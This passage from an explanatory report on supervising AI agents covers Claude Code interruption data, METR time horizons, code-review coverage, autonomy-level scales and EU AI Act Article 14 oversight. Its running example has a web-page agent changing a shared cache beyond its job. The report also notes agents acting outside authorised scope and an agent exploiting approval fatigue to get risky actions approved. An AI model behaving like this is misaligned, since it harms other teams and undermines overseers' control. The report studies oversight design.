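The agent's most common reason for stopping to ask is to present several approaches, which is encouraging because it gives the person a say in the agent's sub-goals while changing direction is still easy. If the web-page agent had asked whether to work on the images or the cache, someone might have remembered the other teams.

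But Anthropic warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect how often it asks. The figures also leave out the times when the agent should have asked but didn't.

The reasons for interrupting suggest which problems people notice. Anyone looking at the screen can see that an agent is stuck, and an engineer who knows the code can tell when it is missing a fact. No category specifically covers an agent that is working smoothly on something outside its job, though some corrections may be of that kind. An interruption shows that someone was watching, but only for problems they could see.

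### Running time and task difficulty

The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because many new users arrived and people returned from holiday projects to more limited tasks at work.

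The increase was smooth, without jumps when Anthropic released new models, so Anthropic attributes it partly to growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Those employees know the product unusually well, so other companies may not get the same result.

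People often compare such running times with a much larger number, a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is estimated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model should complete half the time. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR's estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is at least 16 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

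METR added that model to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026. The page explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If an agent were four times faster, a task that takes an expert 16 hours would take it four. METR also marks values above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks it was using, so the upper end of the interval means little.

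METR found that GPT-5, an older model, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its 50 per cent horizon, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The 50 per cent figure is an average across these tasks, so it would help a supervisor less than knowing which third a job belongs to.

METR's tasks are also better specified than ordinary work, with clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check. Anthropic sees a gap between what models can handle and the freedom people give them, which it calls a deployment overhang. But a model that can finish a well-specified task may still misjudge the scope of a loosely specified one.

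In November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, so the supervisor's judgment still adds a great deal in this case.

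OpenAI's figures on its own research show a similar unevenness. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run and serve models. A researcher who got used to relying on an agent for monitoring could easily trust it too much to write that code.

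These researchers also supervise several agents at once. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that by mid-October more than two thirds of them ran at least four agents at a time, and over a tenth ran at least 16. Agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher every day. A researcher who spent eight hours a day only on supervision would have about ten minutes for each hour of that work, so fan-out is now an ordinary constraint in office work.

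### Reviewing the finished code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The firm supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

The increase came ten months later. Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same month, and attributed a smaller increase to AI, to about 1.46 times the baseline. Even this estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

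Review changed at the same time:

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| With at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| With an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| With a human review that included a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| With only silent human approval | About 50% | About 50% |

The percentages don't reflect the growth in volume. The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. If the percentages and these growth figures share a starting point, then for every 100 earlier pull requests, of which people reviewed 89 and commented on 39, there were later 310, of which people reviewed about 211 and commented on about 65. On that assumption, people reviewed more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed also rose, from 11 to about 99.

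The typical reviewer's reviews with comments stayed at about three a month, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have spread the same amount of attention over more work. A reviewer may read a change closely and have nothing to add, so the extra approvals don't prove carelessness.

He and colleagues didn't find that reviewers neglected AI-written code in particular. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-authored were about as likely to receive a human review as the others. The AI-labelled ones also got about 9 per cent more comments and took about 20 per cent longer from the first human review to merging. The decline in coverage seems to have come from the volume and from the company's decision to let software approve some changes.

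The usual warning signs didn't appear. The share of changes that developers later reverted didn't rise, and bug fixes were no more likely than new features to follow soon after an AI-authored change. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although a footnote gives it as 91 per cent earlier and 85 per cent later. That is a small drop, but it means the share of proposed changes that were never merged rose from 9 to 15 per cent.

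The flat revert rate doesn't prove that the missing human reviews were unnecessary. Automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, but developers revert a change only after someone has noticed a problem and traced it to that change. If an agent's edit makes another team's page show customers yesterday's prices, that team may fix its own page and never touch the edit. He et al. acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. They found no sudden drop in quality, but that doesn't show that quality held up.

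The firm was also an unusually favourable case because it had no limit on tool spending and many new code repositories. The gain was small and uncertain in the older repositories.

### Review outside one company

Public code shows a similar decline, but the cause is harder to identify. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related code repositories from 224 organisations. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without traces of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Much of the gap therefore came from who was using AI and how much they submitted.

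The rate dropped below 30 per cent for contributors the paper calls fleet operators, a name that suggests people running many agents. But colleagues were already reviewing only about half of that group's work in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use, so agents can't explain the whole difference.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests by people working with AI closed without explicit review. About two thirds of the pull requests came from contributors who didn't own the code they were changing, and their changes went through faster and with less scrutiny than core members' changes. A cautious project would want more scrutiny of newcomers' changes, because newcomers are the least likely to know what else depends on a shared setting.

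Other evidence suggests that each review takes more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. He et al. found no difference in rounds at their company. The results come from different settings, but both are compatible with people reviewing a smaller share of changes while spending as much effort as before on the ones they review.

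### What users mean by control

Users who ask for control want different things. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) compared two Reddit communities that became active on 30 January 2026. One discussed OpenClaw, software for running an agent on one's own computer. The other discussed Moltbook, a social network where agents post and people mostly watch.

Shi and DiFranzo collected 865 posts and 1,868 comments up to 6 February, used a statistical model to sort the threads into topics by their words, and gave each topic a theme. In the OpenClaw community, 55 per cent of the discussion fell under the theme of human control and 35 per cent under delegating tasks. People there wanted to know what an agent could run, with which permissions, and how to undo its mistakes. Shi and DiFranzo conclude that the Moltbook community was more concerned with legitimacy, such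 as whether a post really came from an agent and who was responsible for it.

The percentages are less certain than they look, because the model that compared the communities had only three topics and one analyst chose a single theme for each. The model assigned 79 per cent of the Moltbook discussion to reliability and the risk of failures, which doesn't fit the conclusion about legitimacy well. That conclusion relies more on separate models of each community and on interpreting their posts. The data also cover one week of excited early discussion, and what people write about control may differ from how they use an agent.

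The distinction still helps in interpreting the coding data. Permission prompts and interruptions give engineers control over the agent's actions, which is the kind of control the OpenClaw users discussed. They don't show the team behind a neighbouring page who changed the cache or whom to ask about it. An engineer could feel fully in control of the agent while the other team had no control.

### Complacency or a different kind of supervision

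Fewer approvals could mean that people have stopped paying attention, as research on the out-of-the-loop problem would predict, or that they have dropped a tedious check and now watch the work as a whole. Anthropic favours the second explanation and argues that rules requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe supports it.

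The rise in interruptions is evidence against simple neglect, since a person who had left the room wouldn't interrupt at all. It also fits the reasons for interrupting that people's behaviour suggested, such as correcting a technical mistake. But occasional glances at the screen would be enough to produce an interruption in one turn out of eleven. The same user could be alert when an agent is stuck and complacent when it is making smooth progress. Watching the work also wouldn't reveal oversight decoupling, in which good results hide a change in how the agent makes its choices.

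The evidence on code review points the other way. At the company He and colleagues studied, people examined a smaller share of the changes and commented on an even smaller share, and no other human activity increased to compensate. It would be unfair to call this complacency, because the reviewers' workload had doubled and the company chose to route work around them. The company would need either more reviewers or fewer changes, rather than the rest or training that might help a tired reviewer.

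Companies that develop agents reported in 2026 that some agents had acted outside their authorised scope, so supervisors need to treat unwanted sub-goals as a real risk.

Anthropic could learn more from data it already has. If experienced users have moved to watching the agent, their interruptions should cluster just before or after its mistakes. If they are mostly reacting to delays, the interruptions should cluster around long pauses. The company could also follow the same people over time, instead of comparing new users with those who remain after 750 sessions.

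### Testing whether people catch an agent's mistake

Usage records can't show how well people supervise agents, because nobody knows which errors people missed. In a controlled experiment, researchers can plant errors and check whether people catch them. For example, they could take recordings of an agent working on a website and add an unwanted sub-goal, such as changing a shared cache, to some of them. They would randomly give each participant the agent's plan, its full log or the summary it wrote, and the participant would decide whether to let the work go live.

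Each kind of record could leave people unaware of the change to the cache for a different reason. An early plan might not mention the cache at all, while the log would include the change among hundreds of other lines. Some summaries should mention the change and others should omit it, to show whether people miss it even when they have been told.

The test should include both new and experienced users. If complacency is the better explanation, experienced users should miss more of the planted changes than new users given the same record. If they have learned to watch well, they should catch at least as many while reading less. The researchers would also have to count false alarms, because a participant who rejects everything would catch every planted change.

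Unwanted changes would have to be rare, because people who expect one in half the recordings will search much harder than they do at work. If one recording in 50 contained an unwanted change, 200 participants who each judged 50 recordings would have 200 chances in total to catch one. That is a large experiment for a single result, but participants who judged fewer recordings would have little time to get used to an agent that is nearly always right.

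## A five-level scale for AI agents based on the user's role

The role that an agent's developer planned for a supervisor partly determines what the supervisor sees of the agent's work. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) built a scale around that role in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developer designed it to operate without its user's involvement. The user is the person or other AI agent that makes the initial request.

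### The five roles

| Level and role | Who plans | When the agent turns to the user | How the user can control it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user | It waits for the user to call on it, or suggests an action and waits for approval | Full control of the work |
| 2. Collaborator | The user and the agent together | Often, while each works on their own part | Edit the plan and the agent's work, or take over at any point |
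| 3. Consultant | Mostly the agent | When it wants the user's expertise, preferences or feedback | Pause it and request changes, but perhaps not take over directly |
| 4. Approver | The agent | When it gets stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential | Approve or refuse, and decide beforehand which actions need approval |
| 5. Observer | The agent | Never | Read the logs and switch it off |

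The name "consultant" can be confusing. It means that the agent consults the user.

Feng and colleagues compare the levels by imagining a user who wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy. The agent has the same model and tools at every level. An operator decides to read reports first and look for data later, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises what the operator finds. A collaborator and the agent both edit a shared plan, and the collaborator might leave the reading to the agent but analyse the data themselves. A consultant comments on the agent's plan and advises it on which research to explore further. An approver can see the plan, but the agent doesn't ask for comments on it. An observer receives the finished report.

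The difference between levels 3 and 4 is clearest when the agent chooses a format for the report. At level 3, it may ask what the user wants from the report. At level 4, it chooses a casual document with bullet points and asks the user to confirm. As the approver, the user can refuse and get alternatives, but the agent has already narrowed the choice.

Feng and colleagues recommend level 1 for high-stakes expert work and for people who are still learning a skill, and level 4 for work with many low-stakes decisions. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. Exceptions might include agents in closed environments and tasks where human intervention makes the results worse.

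### Autonomy as a design choice

On this view, a developer can choose an agent's level separately from its capability. For example, the developer could have a very capable agent ask before every action, or let a weak one work alone on a simple, well-defined task.

Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency depends partly on the agent's tools. A program that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day unattended. The web-page team could therefore have protected the cache either by removing the agent's access to server settings, which would have reduced its agency, or by making it ask first, which would have reduced its autonomy.

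An agent's capability still limits the choice of level. The agent has to recognise what it doesn't know and what the user could tell it, or making the user a consultant will achieve little.

People may also misunderstand the role a developer has given them. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites a study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure of their role, and some misunderstood when they needed to take over from the agent.

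### The web-page agent under two designs

With the settings used earlier to rate it on the ten-level scale, the web-page agent is at level 4. It makes the plan, asks before it changes the page's code and otherwise carries on alone. The team could redesign it for level 3 without changing its model or tools:

| Moment | With an approver (level 4) | With a consultant (level 3) |
|---|---|---|
| The start | It shows its plan and begins | It asks for comments on the plan, and whether anything matters more than speed |
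| The images | It asks the engineer to approve a finished edit | It asks which pictures have to stay sharp, then makes the edit |
| The page is still too slow | It changes the cache, because nothing on the approval list covers that | It suggests the cache or the database as the next step and asks what the engineer knows about each |
| The helper agents | It starts them | It proposes how to divide the work and asks for comments |

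In the third row, the consultant can influence whether the agent makes the cache a sub-goal. An approver would have less influence, even if the team had put server settings on the approval list, because the agent would have decided to work on the cache before asking for approval.

The level 3 design takes more of the engineer's time, and it works only if the agent brings up the cache. The original plan would not have mentioned the cache, because the agent turned to it only after the images. The agent might also treat the change as a detail that needs no discussion.

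Neither design gives the other teams a role. They didn't make the request, so by the paper's definition they aren't users. The engineer could answer every question thoughtfully without knowing that those teams exist.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent can operate. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. The published version of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests this body could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, or a company.

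A certificate would apply only to a particular combination of model, instructions, tools and working environment. If the developer gave the agent a new tool for editing databases, for example, the certificate would need renewing. This rule is sensible for changes that developers make, but agents can also make changes themselves. The web-page agent can write a program that does something none of its original tools could do, and the certifier might not hear about it.

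Certificates could help testers decide what to examine, such as long-term planning at levels 4 and 5, or how well the agent decides when to ask for feedback at levels 2 and 3. But Feng and colleagues warn against treating a lower level as safe. If one agent can make money alone and another needs only a simple approval to do the same, the risks are similar.

Developers of multi-agent systems could also use the certificates to predict which agents will work well together. If every agent were at level 1, they would all wait for instructions, while agents that were all at level 5 might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer the system or find its faults. Feng and colleagues expect a mixture of levels, or many agents at level 2, to be more useful.

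However, a certificate doesn't guarantee that a person is involved, because the user can be another agent. Suppose the web-page agent's two helpers have level 4 certificates. When one of them needs approval to delete the original images, it correctly asks its user, which is the web-page agent. A helper's certificate would be more informative if it stated which requests must reach a person.

### Measuring an agent's level

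Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it doesn't reach a chosen success rate, a person or another AI system helps it a little more in each round, starting with simple approvals and moving on to consultation. The agent's level depends on the least help it needs to reach that success rate.

Suppose the target is 80 per cent, and an agent gets these invented results before and after a model update:

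| Help from the user | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 82% |
| Approvals only | 70% | 88% |
| Consultation | 85% | 93% |

The agent moves from level 3 to level 5, although nobody has changed when it is supposed to ask for help. If the tester then raised the target to 90 per cent, the updated agent would return to level 3. The test therefore measures capability as well as design, although the proposal aims to measure the two separately.

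The rating also doesn't show whether the agent stayed within its job. If the only target were a faster page, the web-page agent could change the cache, pass the test without help and receive a level 5 rating. The tester would learn that the agent can work alone, but not that its work affected other teams.

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, by Stein, Cihon and colleagues, instead scores the code that runs an agent for its possible impact and for the oversight it allows. Feng and colleagues accept that scoring the code costs less and avoids some of the risk of running the agent, but object that it does not capture how the agent and user interact. For the cache, however, it could work better than the assisted evaluation, because an inspector might notice that the agent can change server settings without approval, before it does so. A certifier would probably want both methods.

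### Old objections to a new scale

Unlike the ten-level list published in 2000, the scale describes the user's role at every level. Feng and colleagues also list the controls each level needs. At level 2, for example, the user and the agent need a shared view of their progress. The scale covers who makes the plan, so it comes closer to addressing the choice of sub-goals than the earlier list did.

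But the scale still gives a whole agent one number, which was Miller's main objection to levels. The web-page agent is at level 4 for the images but behaves more like a level 5 agent when it starts its helpers. The levels also combine features that developers can vary separately. Claude Code can plan and carry out a long job with few approvals, as at level 4, but the user can interrupt it and edit the code themselves, as at level 2.

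More seriously, the agent may decide when level 4 applies. It is supposed to ask before consequential actions, but if the user hasn't listed them, the agent has to recognise them itself. An agent that considers the cache change routine won't ask about it. The approver then becomes an observer for that action, even though the agent is still certified at level 4.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge this problem but do not resolve it. They also worry that approvers will lose interest and approve requests without thinking, and that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could exploit this to get riskier actions approved. A certifier could test how often an agent recognises a consequential action, but only with actions the certifier has thought of.

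Taking the decision away from the model would solve part of the problem. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) explains that approval checkpoints can be built into an agent's harness, the software that turns the model's output into actions. A harness could enforce a rule about shared settings, but somebody would still have to specify which settings are shared.

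### Separate dimensions and human leadership

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, avoid a single number by rating agents on four dimensions, each from 0 to 5:

- Autonomy: how far the agent can act without outside direction or control.
- Efficacy: how much it can affect its environment, and how consequential that environment is.
- Goal complexity: how complicated the goals are that it can form or pursue.
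- Generality: how wide a range of tasks it can handle.

They give ratings for several systems. The ratings for the web-page agent are illustrative:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Web-page agent | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

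AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same level of autonomy but differ in their other properties. A scale that measured only autonomy would not distinguish a program that can only play a game from one that can operate a computer.

Goal complexity is the most relevant dimension here. At level 3, an agent can break a goal into sub-goals and pursue them fairly directly, and at level 4 it can balance and sequence many of them. At level 5, it can also generate its own goals without limit and interpret vague objectives. The web-page agent is between levels 4 and 5, because "make this page faster" is vague but still limits what it should do.

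Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explain that people can test an agent with a simple goal by comparing its output with its instructions, but that complex goals involve long plans and trade-offs that are hard to check. The web-page team could use their goal-complexity rating to anticipate that difficulty, but not to tell whether the agent had permission to work on the cache, because the rating describes the agent's ability.

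The efficacy scale fits software agents less well. It has three kinds of environment: simulated, physical, and "mediated", where an agent affects the outside world only through people. The web-page agent changes real servers directly but doesn't handle physical objects, so it doesn't clearly fit any of the three.

In *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) rank agents mainly by technique. Their levels run from tools without AI, through rule-based systems and language models with memory, to agents with a personality that work with other agents. Gao and colleagues admit that this ranking is centred on technology, and add a principle of human leadership. Under this principle, advanced agents may modify operational goals, but people define the fundamental goals and make the critical decisions.

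The principle would let the web-page agent switch from the images to the database without asking. It is less helpful for the cache, because someone still has to decide whether what looks like an operational goal to the page team is a critical decision for other teams.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe self-chosen sub-goals best, because they rate goal complexity separately from autonomy. The consultant role is more useful for designing oversight, because it gives a person a say while the agent is still choosing its sub-goals. A team could use both, for example by requiring any agent with a goal complexity of 4 or more to consult someone before it adds a sub-goal. The harness would still need to protect shared settings in case the agent failed to ask.

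### Who uses these schemes

The clearest use of the five roles is in a risk framework from the Responsible AI Institute. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) treats levels 1 and 2 as low risk, 3 and 4 as medium and 5 as high. It combines the level with twelve other ratings, and a high score on any one of these makes the agent high-risk. A system of several agents gets the rating of its riskiest agent.

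*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also used the scale to select agents for study, requiring at least level 2 for the 30 it documented. It treated this as equivalent to autonomy level 3 in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme, where an agent does most tasks independently but needs a person's input for critical decisions. That description sounds closer to the consultant role than to the collaborator role of level 2, so even researchers who know both schemes well may find it hard to translate between them.

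The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) instead uses four levels, which Lassiter and Bent reproduce: the system only recommends, acts if a person approves, acts unless a person stops it, or acts without any human involvement. These levels resemble parts of the ten-level list and don't cover who chose the task. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, the OECD treats forming goals independently as a matter of agency, separate from autonomy.

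In a report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues classify systems by whether one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share a set of rules, or no central authority exists. This classification is more helpful for the cache than any of the user roles. If all the teams work for one company, it can impose a rule on every agent that uses the cache, but if some teams belong to other firms, the firms have to agree on a rule.

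It is less clear whether any regulator or major developer has formally adopted the five roles or Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's dimensions. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, but his paper doesn't commit the company to using the dimensions.

Adoption might also change less than the choice of level suggests. In the framework by Liu and colleagues, an agent scores high for possible harm if its effects could be public-facing. Customers use the web page, so the agent would be high-risk whether the engineer was its approver or its consultant.

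## Article 14 of the EU AI Act and limits set before the agent acts

Unlike the framework by Liu and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act probably wouldn't treat the web-page agent as high-risk. Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, which include safety components of regulated products, and systems intended for use in any of eight areas, such as education, employment and justice. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents by use. It classifies an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk, while one that writes and deploys code mainly faces rules on transparency and product security.

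For the systems that do count as high-risk, Article 14 makes human oversight a legal requirement.

### What the overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current wording. Providers, the companies that develop a system and put it on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it must suit those risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider can build the measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

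The fourth paragraph lists what the people in charge must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

| Point | The overseer must be able to | What this seems to presuppose |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it and detect anomalies | Someone knows what normal operation looks like |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | A person uses the output |
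| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | There is a distinct output |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A decision comes before the effect, or people can undo the effect |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | There is a place to stop it and a known safe state |

Points (b), (c) and (d) fit a system that gives a person one result at a time. A bank employee who gets a credit score can question it, ignore it or ask for another before anyone refuses the loan. Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This rule works only because a match is a single event, and the deployer can wait for people to check it before acting.

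An agent that answers letters produces hundreds of small results, and most take effect immediately. Nobody can reliably reverse an email after the recipient has read it. Point (a) is easier to apply because an overseer can look for anomalies in a long series of actions as well as in one output, although each action in the series may look normal.

Article 14 mentions automation bias, which is unusual for a law. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes an uneven division of responsibility for the bias between providers and deployers. The provider has to enable awareness of the bias, but awareness alone doesn't prevent approval fatigue. The bias also takes another form with agents, where a person who never opens the agent's log relies on the agent completely without having been persuaded by any of its output.

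The stop button requirement in point (e) is harder to meet than it seems. Perez (2026) observes in *The Law of Stop* that the Act leaves open who may stop a system, when they may do so and what counts as a safe state. Even on an escalator, an unnecessary stop can injure riders. Stopping an agent at one point may leave its activity running elsewhere. If the product team halted the web-page agent, its two helpers might carry on, and the image code might be left half rewritten.

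Perez also examined 1,213 incidents of harm from AI, coded by two language models, and found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of them. Where a stop was possible but absent, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means. A collection of harmful incidents leaves out systems that someone stopped in time, so the percentage is a poor guide to how often people fail to stop AI in general. The finding about technical means is more useful, because a legal right to stop a system is of little use without the means to stop all of it.

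Gardhouse and colleagues trace such difficulties to the whole Act's assumptions that people can draw a clear boundary around a system at deployment, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each party has a clear role. These assumptions are close to the conditions of bounded autonomy. Nannini and colleagues regard a system that changes its own goals without outside control as science fiction, but an agent can violate these assumptions without changing its goal. The web-page agent pursued the goal it was given throughout, and the trouble came from a sub-goal.

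### When the rules apply, and what guidance exists

Article 14 doesn't yet bind anyone. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. According to the National Law Review, it entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, from August 2026 to December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives these dates:

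| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for the areas in Annex III, such as employment and education | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Companies have little guidance on agents in the meantime. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the existing definitions cover agents, which are not a separate category. An agent classed as high-risk must therefore meet the same requirements as any other high-risk system. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

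The Commission has also drafted guidelines on which systems are high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the draft, complex and agentic systems are assessed as a whole and their intended purpose is decisive. So a provider presumably couldn't avoid the rules by dividing the screening of job applicants among five small agents. European standards bodies are working on a more detailed standard for logging, transparency and human oversight, with a target of late 2026. It was still a confidential working draft when Nannini and colleagues wrote in April.

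### Forty messages an hour

Baum, Kiener, Langer and Laux proposed a way to oversee agents that, in their view, is compatible with Article 14. Their example is an agent that handles correspondence for a researcher who leads a group. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules and declines meetings, and passes on whatever needs her attention. Her correspondents include students, collaborators, journalists and administrators, who are entitled to different degrees of confidentiality.

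As an illustration, suppose the agent handles 40 items an hour and the researcher needs 90 seconds to check each one. Checking everything would take 40 × 90 = 3,600 seconds, or the whole hour.

She could check one item in ten at random, which would take six minutes an hour. In a 40-hour week the agent would handle 1,600 items and she would check 160 of them. If the agent wrongly forwarded three confidential manuscripts that week, she would miss all three about 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

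Some problems can't be found by reviewing decisions one at a time. Baum and colleagues imagine that the agent has a good reason each time it declines a meeting, such as that the slot is taken or the topic seems minor. Students tend to ask at short notice, so their requests for supervision lose out to appointments that journalists and collaborators made earlier. After a week, the students have hardly seen their supervisor. She might have approved every refusal, but she would object to the overall pattern.

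A weekly count of refusals by type of sender would reveal this, so reviewing overall patterns is more useful than Baum and colleagues suggest. But someone would have to think of sorting the refusals by sender type, which requires knowing beforehand that supervision matters. The students would also have lost a week by the time the count was reviewed.

### Near and distant reasons

Baum and colleagues build on meaningful human control, a philosophical account of what it takes for a machine to remain under human control when nobody is steering it. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for it in 2018:

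- Tracking: the system's behaviour responds to the relevant people's reasons, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a position to bear moral responsibility for it.

The reasons for an action can be near or distant. In an example from Giulio Mecacci, a self-driving car slows for a pedestrian and merges at the right moment, so it responds well to near reasons. The driver's plan to get home safely instead of quickly is a distant reason, and the car may drive the whole trip without responding to it.

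The correspondence agent has the same weakness. A full calendar is a near reason to decline a meeting, while the researcher's commitment to her students is a distant one. She could test whether the agent tracks the distant reason by telling it that a student is about to submit a thesis. If its choices about that student's meetings don't change, it isn't tracking that reason.

A human secretary picks up many distant reasons by working in the group, and the researcher can ask him whether he sees why something matters. Baum and colleagues argue that an agent has no such professional upbringing and that a conversation may not change its dispositions. The researcher therefore has to write her distant reasons down. Their point about reliability is fair, but a current agent that has read several years of her letters may pick up more of her habits than the contrast implies. It would also learn any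 bad habits she has.

### The normative agenda

This kind of oversight is anticipatory, because the researcher does much of it before the agent acts. She writes a normative agenda, which is a set of rules, constraints, values and escalation conditions, and the agent then plans and works by itself within it. In terms of Sheridan's five functions, most of her effort moves from monitoring to planning and teaching beforehand and to learning afterwards. She still oversees the agent reactively, but under conditions set by the agenda.

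An agenda has four kinds of content. A short draft for the researcher might read:

| Content | Draft entry |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Answer routine messages within a working day. When requests compete for a slot, supervision comes before interviews and administration. |
| Authorisation boundaries | The agent may book and decline meetings. It may send an unpublished manuscript to that paper's co-authors and to nobody else. It may not promise money, authorship or a reference. |
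| Considerations | A request at short notice can still be important. Unpublished results belong to everyone who worked on them. |
| Escalation triggers | Hand a message back if two entries point to different answers, if someone wants material for a new purpose, if the agent is about to decline the same student twice in a row, or if a fourth manuscript would go out in one week. |

Some of this is already settled for the researcher, because supervisors have duties to students and her university sets the confidentiality rules. Her roles can also conflict, for example when a student needs urgent help on the day a funder expects a report.

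Baum and colleagues want the agenda's entries to work as reasons that allow exceptions. The researcher may normally ignore unexpected media requests, but not if the journalist turns out to be an old collaborator. No list of rules could include every such exception, so they ask for an agenda that is explicit and easy to revise rather than complete.

A written agenda is useless unless something makes the agent follow it. Three kinds of mechanism can help. Training can make the model responsive to the reasons in the agenda. The agent's software can limit which tools it uses. Outside the agent, a mail server or operating system can block an action regardless of the agent's goals.

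### A co-author with a newspaper column

Suppose a co-author of an unpublished paper writes to the researcher one afternoon, asking for the latest manuscript by evening so that she can describe the results in her new newspaper column. The student who did most of the experiments hasn't finished his thesis.

The immediate reasons favour sending the manuscript, since the columnist is a co-author, the boundary permits it, and the agent is supposed to answer promptly. The consideration about shared results counts against it, because publication could harm the student. Two triggers apply because two entries now conflict and the columnist wants the material for a new purpose. The agent should hold the manuscript, tell her that a reply will follow, and show the researcher the request, the conflicting entries and the deadline.

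The researcher calls the student and then offers the columnist an interview after the thesis is finished. She also corrects the agenda. Co-authors may have a manuscript to work on the paper, but not to write about it elsewhere.

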